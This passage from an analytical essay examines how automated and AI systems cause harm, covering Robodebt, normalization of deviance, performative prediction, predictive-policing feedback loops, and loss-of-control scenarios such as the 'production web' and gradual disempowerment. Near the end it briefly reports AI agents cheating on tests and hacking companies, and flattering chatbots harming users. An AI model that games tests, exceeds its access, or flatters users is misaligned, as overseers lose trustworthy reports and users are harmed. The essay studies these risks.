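In late 2014, before the scheme existed, DSS lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. DHS's own analysis showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount calculated by hand. When DSS objected again in January 2015, a DHS manager removed the references to averaging from the draft briefing. The version that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed on February 20 still mentioned that the law would have to change. By March 3, the draft for Cabinet said no legislation was required. The commission found that the manager had set out to mislead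 Cabinet.

DHS then ran a pilot with 2,600 people, and about 60% of them did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Since the planned system would average the income of anyone who did not reply, this result alone was enough to predict a large number of wrong debts. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department but never sent it to her in writing.

In September 2016, DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organizations, wrote to the minister in December to explain why averaging gave wrong results. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had been raising concerns for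 about a year, wrote to the head of the department that month. In March a member of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but DHS kept using it and did not appeal the ruling.

The overseers were relying on one another. Ministers defended the scheme by citing the Ombudsman's report of April 2017. The Ombudsman had relied heavily on a letter stating that the scheme was lawful, which the head of DSS had signed without checking. In 2018 the outside law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. DSS paid the invoice but never had the advice finalized.

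Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

The Australian government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The Robodebt scheme had a savings target of A$4.772 billion, but it saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million. The royal commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide, and was confident that there had been other such deaths. It also listed a loss of faith in government among the effects, a systemic harm in addition to the harm to individuals.

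The case for Leveson's school is that an analyst who drew this structure in 2015 would have asked what enforced the constraint once the officers were gone. Only the recipient's reply did, and the pilot showed that most people did not reply. But the lawyers at DSS had already found the central flaw without STAMP. The structure lacked someone with the information and authority to stop the scheme, and a reason to use that authority. Leveson's model does include responsibility, authority and accountability. Several of the commission's recommendations repair parts of this structure, for instance by publishing important tribunal decisions, attaching legal advice to budget proposals and giving frontline staff a way to be heard. The commission acknowledged that whether they work will depend on the government of the day.

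### Were the famous disasters foreseen?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the dangers behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Challenger were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon", for social, political and economic reasons. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank. An internal stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly, and its risk department responded by changing the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off the run that destroyed it.

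Kroll and colleagues conclude that scores for an AI model's safety, bias or alignment (how well it does what people intend) describe a component. The "AUC" in the paper's title is a common measure of a model's accuracy on a benchmark. Filters and guard models, which check another model's output, are components too. Good components are necessary, but they do not make a hospital, court or welfare office that uses the model safe. Their example is a hospital program that chose patients for extra care and used past spending to estimate how sick they were. Its developers had worried about bias, but the program still underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the US health system spends less on them for the same illness.

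Kroll and colleagues recommend assigning critics to challenge safety claims, but they warn that a critic who lacks independence, information or influence can make a company look careful without reducing the danger. In experiments on team discussions, an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the others saw the dissent as a formality.

The claim that the dangers were well known is too strong. Kroll and colleagues write that the Challenger risk was known "by some", spread across many teams, and elsewhere they repeat Perrow's view that designers would probably have removed a failure they had foreseen. A few engineers can know about a risk without their organization knowing about it. Leveson's model explains this gap better than simply calling the risk "known", because it includes which controller had which information.

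### When deviance becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in her 1996 study of the 1986 Challenger launch, which killed its crew of seven. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Because those flights returned safely, managers came to accept the erosion. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to see breaches of safety norms as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. On the night before the launch, engineers worried about the cold had to prove that flying was unsafe, whereas earlier practice had required proof that it was safe. In Vaughan's account, the managers who approved the launch sincerely believed in it.

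Robodebt fits this account only partly. DHS had occasionally used averaging for years, usually with the recipient's agreement, and the belief that it was an established lawful practice became so entrenched that the department's lawyers could not question it. But the commission also found that some officials knew this belief was wrong and hid it.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They describe four mechanisms:

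- pressure to release products
- false assurance from earlier releases that went well
- divisions within a company that keep bad news from decision-makers
- overseers who lose their independence

AI companies largely write, test and enforce their own safety policies, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing employees certifying the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. They recommend requiring separate evidence of safety for each new generation of models, and letting safety teams delay a release without approval from the managers who want to ship it.

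The comparison is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters, which they say show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Many companies presumably tolerate small deviations for years without an accident. AI also has few settled norms to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues see this as a danger in itself, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard.

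### Three objections

Perrow's objection that warnings look significant only after an accident is strong for Three Mile Island but weaker for Robodebt, because the 2014 advice concerned the proposal itself and DHS's own figures showed the size of the error. Outsiders had less evidence. Whiteford told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, that when he warned about the error in 2017, he thought officials "can't possibly have done that".

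Leveson's list of assumptions is the school's best reply to the hindsight objection, because designers write it before anyone knows the outcome. The commission similarly recommended that departments document the basis for the assumptions in budget measures of this kind. Comparing a written estimate of how many people would reply with the pilot, in which 60% did not reply, would have given a warning without hindsight.

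A second objection is that a control model needs a controller, and a market may have none. In the town with the navigation app, the company controls the routes and the council controls the street, but nobody controls the total traffic. A follower of Leveson would reply that the model still helps, because it shows that the council can ban a turn but doesn't know how many cars the app will send. The remedy would be to make the company share that number. Where the firms operate in many countries and no council has authority over all of them, the analysis can only show that a controller is missing, and creating one is a political task.

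Before drawing a control structure, the analyst also has to decide which controllers to include. Leveson criticises older methods for relying on a similar choice. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, investigators could have explained the pilot's wrong entry in the flight computer in at least seven ways, from haste to inconsistent charts to the lack of an international standard. Their choice of explanation would have depended more on them than on the crash. The choice of which controllers to include depends on the analyst in the same way. The Royal Commission examined ministers, lawyers and tribunals, but left the political responsibility of the minister for human services in 2015 to "Parliament and the electorate".

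Leveson responds that analysts should begin with the losses people want to avoid and include whatever could cause them. This makes the choice of what to include less arbitrary, but somebody still has to decide whose losses count. DHS consulted no welfare organizations before the launch. ACOSS raised the averaging, the penalty and the difficulty of finding old payslips in a letter to the minister in December 2016, three months after the full rollout.

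## The view that harm builds up through feedback without an accident

The third view is that some of the largest harms from AI will have no clear starting point, unlike the accident at Three Mile Island, where investigators could say when the trouble started and which valve stuck. Each month's use of AI slightly changes the conditions for the next, until a market or an institution no longer works as it did. Whether this happens depends on feedback loops, and often more on a loop's strength than on the size of the first disturbance.

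### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose a push changes something by s, and feedback returns a further change of g × s. The next round adds g × g × s, and so on. If g is between 0 and 1, the total s + gs + g²s + … is s/(1 − g). A loop that returns half of each change therefore doubles the initial change, and one that returns nine-tenths multiplies it by ten. If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. If g is negative, each round partly reverses the last, as when the queue in the side street turned drivers away.

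For a push of 1, the total change grows like this:

| g | After one round | After ten rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 18.5 | No limit |

After one round, the loops with g = 0.9 and g = 1.1 have similar totals, 1.9 and 2.1. Few measurements of social effects are precise enough to tell them apart, so a short pilot can fail to show whether a loop will level off or keep growing. Small errors in g also matter a lot near 1, since raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final total.

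No real loop grows forever, because g falls once something runs out, such as drivers, money or police patrols. "No limit" means only that the loop keeps growing until it reaches such a limit.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out the mathematics of one common kind of feedback loop, performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of house-price forecasts that influence real prices, which then influence the next forecasts.

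In ordinary machine learning, developers choose a model's settings, written θ, to minimize its average error on data from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution of cases that appears once people act on the model with settings θ. The relevant measure is then the model's average error on D(θ), which they call performative risk.

When a model's use changes the data it is scored on, the model can be good in two senses. A performatively stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate is scored on the data that its own use would produce, a measure called performative risk.

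The two can differ, as in this invented example, which uses Perdomo and colleagues' formula for a biased coin. A school predicts which students will pass an exam, and teachers give more time to those with good prospects. Without predictions, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would pass, 20 points above and below 50%. Every 10 points by which a prediction differs from 50% moves the pass rate 2 points in the same direction, so g = 0.2.

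1. The first model learns from old records and predicts 70% and 30%. Teachers act on this, and 74% and 26% pass.
2. The school retrains the model, which now predicts 74% and 26%. This time 74.8% and 25.2% pass.
3. Further retraining settles at 75% and 25%. The gap from 50% is 25 points, or 20/(1 − 0.2).

The model is now stable. It predicts that 25% of group B will pass, and 25% do. Anyone comparing predictions with results would find no error, even though five in every 100 students in group B now fail because of the predictions.

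The most accurate model in this example predicts pass rates of 83.3% and 16.7%, and the real rates become 76.7% and 23.3%. Its predictions are too extreme, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because extreme predictions make the results more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Group B does even worse under this model.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a way to find predictors that actively shape the data but whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. Checking accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

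Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated retraining settles down when ε < γ/β. In this condition, ε measures how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from their best values, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes when the settings or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so this factor is an upper bound on g. Similar assumptions also guarantee that the stable and best models are close together when ε is small.

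If people respond too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A model retrained on the latest outcome then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic theory assumes a world without memory, where earlier models don't affect how people respond to the current one. In the school, this would mean that a student who failed last year because of a prediction starts this year no worse off. Later researchers have added versions with memory, and any account of harm that accumulates over decades needs one.

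### Predictive policing

The best-known loop of this kind comes from policing. Police in Los Angeles and other American cities used a program called PredPol in the 2010s. Each recorded crime raised the program's predicted crime rate for that area, and the effect then faded, as the risk of aftershocks does after an earthquake. The program learned from crimes that residents reported and crimes that officers discovered on patrol. Its predictions influenced where officers patrolled, and so which crimes they discovered.

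*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback in predictive policing with an urn of colored balls. One officer covers two neighborhoods, A and B. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in A and black balls for recorded crimes in B.

1. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, notes its color and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the neighborhood of that color.
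3. If the officer discovers a crime, the urn gains another ball of the same color. If not, nothing changes.

If neighborhoods A and B have the same crime rate, the urn model does not reliably divide patrols equally between them. The long-run split is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, A's share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If officers instead discover a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, because the black balls for B multiply slightly faster than the red balls for A and nothing corrects the imbalance.

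Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model on data for Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. The neighborhood with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls and a randomly chosen one with 7. Estimates of daily drug use incidents based on public health data differed far less, at 3.69 and 2.36. Patrols allocated in proportion to these estimates would have gone to the first neighborhood 61% of the time, but in the simulation that neighborhood ended up with all the patrols.

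Reported crimes weaken the loop because residents call the police regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues stress that this does not remove the error, but the error can be small. With crime rates of 10% and 11% and equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, their formula sends 53.6% of patrols to B, whose fair share is 52.4%. The runaway result therefore depends heavily on discovered crimes dominating the data, which is more plausible for drug offenses than for burglary. However, PredPol itself still seemed vulnerable in their simulations when the data included many reported incidents.

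Ensign and colleagues propose leaving some discovered crimes out of the program's data. If police spend 90% of their days in A, the department drops 90% of the crimes they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in B. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the estimated crime rates without changing the program's internal workings. The remedy assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, in which case the remedy might fail.

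The urn model also holds crime rates constant, although patrols may deter crime. If they do, a neighborhood that gets more patrols could produce fewer crime records over time, which would weaken the feedback loop.

Later work supports parts of this account. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods and largely avoided white ones. This is evidence that the predictions were skewed, but the skew could have come from the original records without any amplification. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the journalist Caroline Haskins's explanation of why a model that suits earthquakes goes wrong in policing. Seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens, but police are not everywhere and can miss crimes.

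Testing whether feedback amplifies bias requires following patrols over time. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) did this for three systems in a simulated Baltimore and found that racial bias grew in most scenarios. Where it shrank, patrols were moving away from the group that had received most of them at the start, so a longer run might have produced a bias in the other direction. The systems also responded differently to feedback. These simulations suggest that amplification is common in such models, but how strong the feedback is in a real police department is still unclear.

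### Where a loop enters

Feedback can alter different parts of the process that turns data into decisions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) summarizes a classification based mainly on work by Pagan and colleagues.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which groups appear in the data | People whom a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it, so the next version learns less from them |
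| Individual | A person's own characteristics | The ranking of posts changes what a reader likes |
| Feature | A recorded measure that the model uses | A rejected loan application lowers the applicant's credit score |
| Model | Which outcomes anyone observes | A lender learns about repayment only from applicants it approved |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
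| Adversarial | The behavior of people who want a certain score | A patient exaggerates symptoms to qualify for extra care |

The police urn is a model loop because crime stays the same and only the records change. The school is an outcome loop. Filtering the records can repair a model loop, but the school's records are accurate, so the only remedy is for teachers to act differently.

Fybish and Susnjak also separate self-fulfilling loops from self-negating ones. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct in the data. If a hospital gives extra follow-up to patients whom a model predicts will return, fewer of them return. The hospital wants this second, dampening loop. But if it retrains the model on these results, the new model may rate similar patients as low-risk, and they may lose the follow-up that kept the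 earlier patients healthy.

### Structural risk

The same reasoning appears, without numbers, in arguments about whole societies. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, and therefore to a careless engineer or a malicious user. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives and options of the people around it, even if it behaves as intended and nobody abuses it.

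Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this view with the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. One prominent interpretation is that this helped turn a crisis into a large war, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

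AI systems and the competition around them influence each other. AI could make submarines and missiles easier to track, so a country fearing for its nuclear deterrent might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Competition also shapes how people build AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had detected early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars.

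The Uber case is good evidence that pressure can make people accept danger. It is weaker evidence for a separate kind of risk, because it was an accident, and Leveson's method also covers the pressure on the engineers. The nuclear example fits the new category better, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe say its plausibility remains to be seen.

### The production web

In one of Critch and Russell's stories, two feedback loops reinforce each other. Employers ask a free prediction program whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate. News of the arrests spreads on social media, and the program then rates those people as even more likely to be arrested.

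Coupling of this kind can matter more than the strength of either loop. Suppose each loop feeds back half of any change in each round, so that a push to one loop alone would eventually double. If each loop also passes 0.4 of its change to the other, the combined change in each round is 0.9 of the change in the round before, and a push to either loop eventually adds up to ten times its original size across the two.

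Their longer story is about a "production web", companies that supply one another without human involvement. It starts with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software turns out to be able to do most of the managers' work, and firms that automate more can negotiate and produce faster than firms that don't. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another. Most people are better off at first, because goods are cheap and severance packages are generous.

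The web's objectives are a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. Once the companies no longer need human workers or customers, nothing in their trade rewards them for protecting people. Auditors cannot follow the records, and by the time the public agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for too many basic needs to switch it off safely. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run short.

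The closed loop is the key step and the one with the least evidence. As evidence that an industry can escape control, Critch and Russell cite oil and tobacco companies, which interfered with regulation for decades. But those companies still needed customers, and no existing group of firms can supply all its own needs without people. The scenario would also require governments to fail to act during the years when the web of companies still depended on human owners, inspectors and buyers.

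### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain more fully why people might lose control without a fight. They call an economy, state or culture aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. It stays aligned partly through people's explicit choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly because it cannot function without their work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs staff who can refuse an order.

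If AI does people's work more cheaply, people lose some of the influence they have because their work is needed. Firms and governments that keep human workers lose ground to those that don't. Wages fall as a share of income, and household spending falls with them. A government that taxes AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. This can happen even if every AI system does what its owner asked and none malfunctions or seeks power.

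The milder version is relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but lose their say over where resources go. In the worse version, absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food because automated businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues' evidence is strongest on how the economy works now. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output, and labor's share of income has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Both figures support the claim that the economy depends on people, and the second also suggests that earlier automation did not end that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI differs because it may do nearly all mental work, leaving displaced workers without more complex jobs to move into.

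Proponents of this view link citizens' political influence to the state's dependence on them, citing states that live on oil revenue and are freer to ignore their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not establish that citizens lose their influence once the state stops depending on them. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

### Accumulative risk

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss that need not end in collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh contrasts the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes collapse.

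Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake content has polluted public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot organize a joint response. Without the earlier damage, the same attack might have caused only temporary disruption.

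The push in 2040 is no larger than before, but the loop's gain, g, has drifted upward. At g = 0.5, a shock doubles before society absorbs it, and at g = 0.9 the same shock grows tenfold. Kasirzadeh gives no such numbers and leaves open where the threshold lies. Her scenario also has a deliberate attack as its trigger, so it combines slow accumulation with misuse and does not show that ordinary use alone would end in collapse.

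| Argument | Premises with some evidence | Premises without direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | Competition leads people to accept dangers they know about | AI will make nuclear deterrents vulnerable enough to encourage a first strike |
| Production web | Industries can obstruct their own regulation | Automated firms could meet all their own needs, and nobody would stop them in time |
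| Gradual disempowerment | Economies and states now depend on human work | AI will replace most of that work, and votes and ownership will not preserve people's influence |
| Accumulative risk | Failures spread between connected systems, as in the COVID-19 pandemic | Separate social harms from AI add up faster than societies recover from them |

### Loops that dampen

The main objection is that these arguments leave out the forces that counteract harm. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only reinforcing feedback and describe a society that slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize against it and change its course, as they have with earlier technologies. He also thinks that fear of advanced AI may cause major conflict before the technology arrives,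 a break he calls a social singularity.

Jedlička is right that neither paper estimates the strength of the opposing forces, but he slightly overstates his criticism. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and the threat of revolt, and argue that automation weakens them. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says in a footnote that researchers do not yet know how different kinds of feedback interact.

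The disagreement is mostly about whether resistance still works when nobody needs the people resisting. Strikes work because employers need workers, so automation could make them ineffective. A council, however, needs only legal authority to close a street to app traffic. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such legal powers are enough, because systems meant to check one another can also corrupt one another, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and culture. They add that a remedy can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supports citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens depend on the state and have less leverage over it. These risks make political safeguards more important, but they do not show that the safeguards must fail.

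Scenarios with a single loop can be tested, despite another objection that nobody can test any of them. In the invented school, the head could hide the predictions from teachers in some randomly chosen classes. If 30% of group B passed in those classes and 25% in the others, the difference would show harm that was not visible in the accuracy figures. A police department could likewise assign a few patrols at random and compare what they found with the program's forecasts.

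Whole societies have no such comparison group. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Researchers could use these measures to see whether the theory's premises are coming true, but they could tell whether people were losing control only if they had agreed in advance which readings would count for or against the theory. Kulveit and colleagues list the critical thresholds as an open question. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations, which can check whether a scenario is consistent but depend on the modeler's guess for g.

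Waiting for better evidence is risky because a strong feedback loop and a runaway one look alike at first. Kolt and colleagues compare the problem to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best early, while the facts are still uncertain, and may be useless later. But early rules would restrict many loops that would have faded on their own, so Kolt and colleagues recommend acting early, with rules that officials can revise as they learn more.

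## The view that institutions will adapt

People who hold the fourth view put most of their trust in revising rules as harm appears. They think nobody can predict most of the harm a new technology will do, so a society gains more from getting good at noticing and repairing damage.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which is predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, from resilience, which is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. Banning a risky drug is anticipation, while an industry that can develop new drugs for new diseases adds to resilience.

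Part of the argument is about money, because what a society spends on preventing predicted failures can't be spent on recovery. Suppose a city has $10 million to spend on safety and suffers one failure a year, which does $10 million of damage. It can fully protect itself against ten kinds of failure at $1 million each, or spend the money on repair crews who halve the damage from any failure. If 100 kinds are equally likely, the protections leave an average loss of $9 million a year, and the crews leave $5 million. If analysts can narrow the list to 15 kinds, the protections leave $3.3 million. The two plans break even at 20 kinds. The better plan therefore depends on how far analysts can shorten the list, which Perrow and Leveson disagree about.

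Wildavsky also argued that small errors teach people what to guard against. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay that discusses him alongside Perrow, quotes his two approaches to risk, "trial and error, and trial without error". Under the second, nobody may try anything until someone has shown it is safe, so people stop finding out what is dangerous. He also thought wealth protects people, since richer populations eat better and see doctors more often. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, he wanted every safety rule to save more people than it kills.

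Three Mile Island was an early test of these ideas. Four days after the accident began, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, denied that it refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". Mistakes, he wrote, only show that risk is part of life. But a half-melted core is not a small error, and he had already described when trial and error would not work. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, wrote that people who saw their world as so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Perrow would say that a nuclear plant is in that position, so he and Wildavsky disagree less about when trial and error fails than about how many systems are that precarious.

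Hollnagel and other safety researchers turned a similar idea into a practice called resilience engineering. Hollnagel says an organization must be able to respond to events, monitor for trouble, learn from experience and anticipate what may come. His Safety-II approach includes anticipation but depends mostly on people adjusting to circumstances. The newcomer who saved the rest of the core at Three Mile Island adjusted, but the managers who got used to eroded seals on the space shuttle were also adjusting. An organization therefore needs some way to tell helpful adjustments from dangerous ones.

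### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument as applied to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI normal because they think people can keep control of it as a tool, and that its effects will arrive only as fast as organizations change. A normal technology can still have major effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal.

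Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the building of products, adoption by users, and the slower changes in firms, norms and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric power didn't noticeably raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old.

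They attribute much of this delay to safety. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness. The example supports their claim that complex models are hard to test, but it is weaker evidence that safety concerns cause the delay, because the tool was already in wide use when outside researchers checked it.

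Narayanan and Kapoor expect established safety practice to handle most AI accidents. Companies can audit a system before use and monitor it afterwards. They can also give it only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible and have it fall back to a safe state when it malfunctions. Much of this comes from Leveson's field, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that analysts can identify most risks before deployment. They expect the market to reward companies that keep their systems under control, and regulation to fill the gaps. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, Cruise lost its license, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these results. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and they themselves give social media as a counterexample, since its harms are hard to trace to a product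 and regulators have been slow.

Their policies fall into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets
- building capacity, through research funding, transparency rules and technical experts in government
- early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading control, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one

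They recommend the first three groups whatever AI turns out to be. They are more cautious about spreading control, which could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, and advise being ready to change course. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI. Such limits can leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one weakness exposes them all, as happened when worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

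*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the link to Wildavsky clearer by arguing that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. Its best evidence is a five-year forecast of AI made in 2021 by an opponent of their view, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his social ones mostly got the direction wrong, which he conceded. Many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, while the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers. A policy based on forecasts would have guarded against the wrong harm.

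### Adapting to capabilities that already exist

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. They trace harm through development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact, and adaptation works on the last three stages. The middle columns of the table give their examples, and the last column applies their scheme to the invented town with the navigation app.

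| Intervention | AI-written phishing emails | High-stakes decisions left to AI | The side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or costlier | Hide staff contact details | Limit automation until systems have proved trustworthy | Ban the turn at rush hour |
| Defence stops the use from causing the initial harm | Train staff and flag suspicious messages | Require human approval and audits | Lengthen the green light |
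| Remedy limits the damage that follows | Keep false documents on the server to mislead thieves | Remove the system from its role | Compensate residents |

Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, then carries it out and measures whether it worked. They call a society resilient if it can keep doing this. Their historical examples suggest that societies can adapt, but slowly. Pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom rose, then fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Smoking also fell, but only decades after people widely understood the danger.

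Later writers have tried to make the idea more practical. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring resilience by first defining which shock a society should withstand and which capacities would help, then choosing indicators of those capacities. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and the point at which almost anyone can obtain it.

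### Errors that teach and errors that don't

Trial and error works best when errors are visible, small and reversible. Visible errors can prompt institutions to respond quickly. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of state laws on advanced AI published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, which called reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies "a warning shot to us all". A hacked company knows that something has happened to it, but Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI's part in a harm is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than with smoking. Institutions can also be slow to correct errors that people can see. Recipients and welfare groups could see Robodebt's errors years before the government acted on them.

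People who hold this view answer that governments can make errors easier to see by requiring companies to report incidents and by protecting whistleblowers. These measures would have helped with Robodebt, where Colleen Taylor's warnings had no effect. They help less when each user is satisfied and the harm is visible only across all users together.

Small trials may also mislead institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations give a system important work only after it has done well in less important work, so a robot that stole paperclips would not be given more responsibility. This is a reasonable defence against a system that misinterprets its instructions. It does not protect against effects that appear only above a threshold, because a navigation app with 300 users an hour does no harm at that scale and passes every trial.

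Some errors cannot be undone. Australia refunded the money it took through Robodebt, but nobody could reverse the deaths. Bernardi and colleagues similarly worry that mass unemployment could cause instability that is harder to repair than the initial job losses. They recommend releasing AI systems in stages to gain time, which is partly a form of anticipation.

### When there is no time to respond

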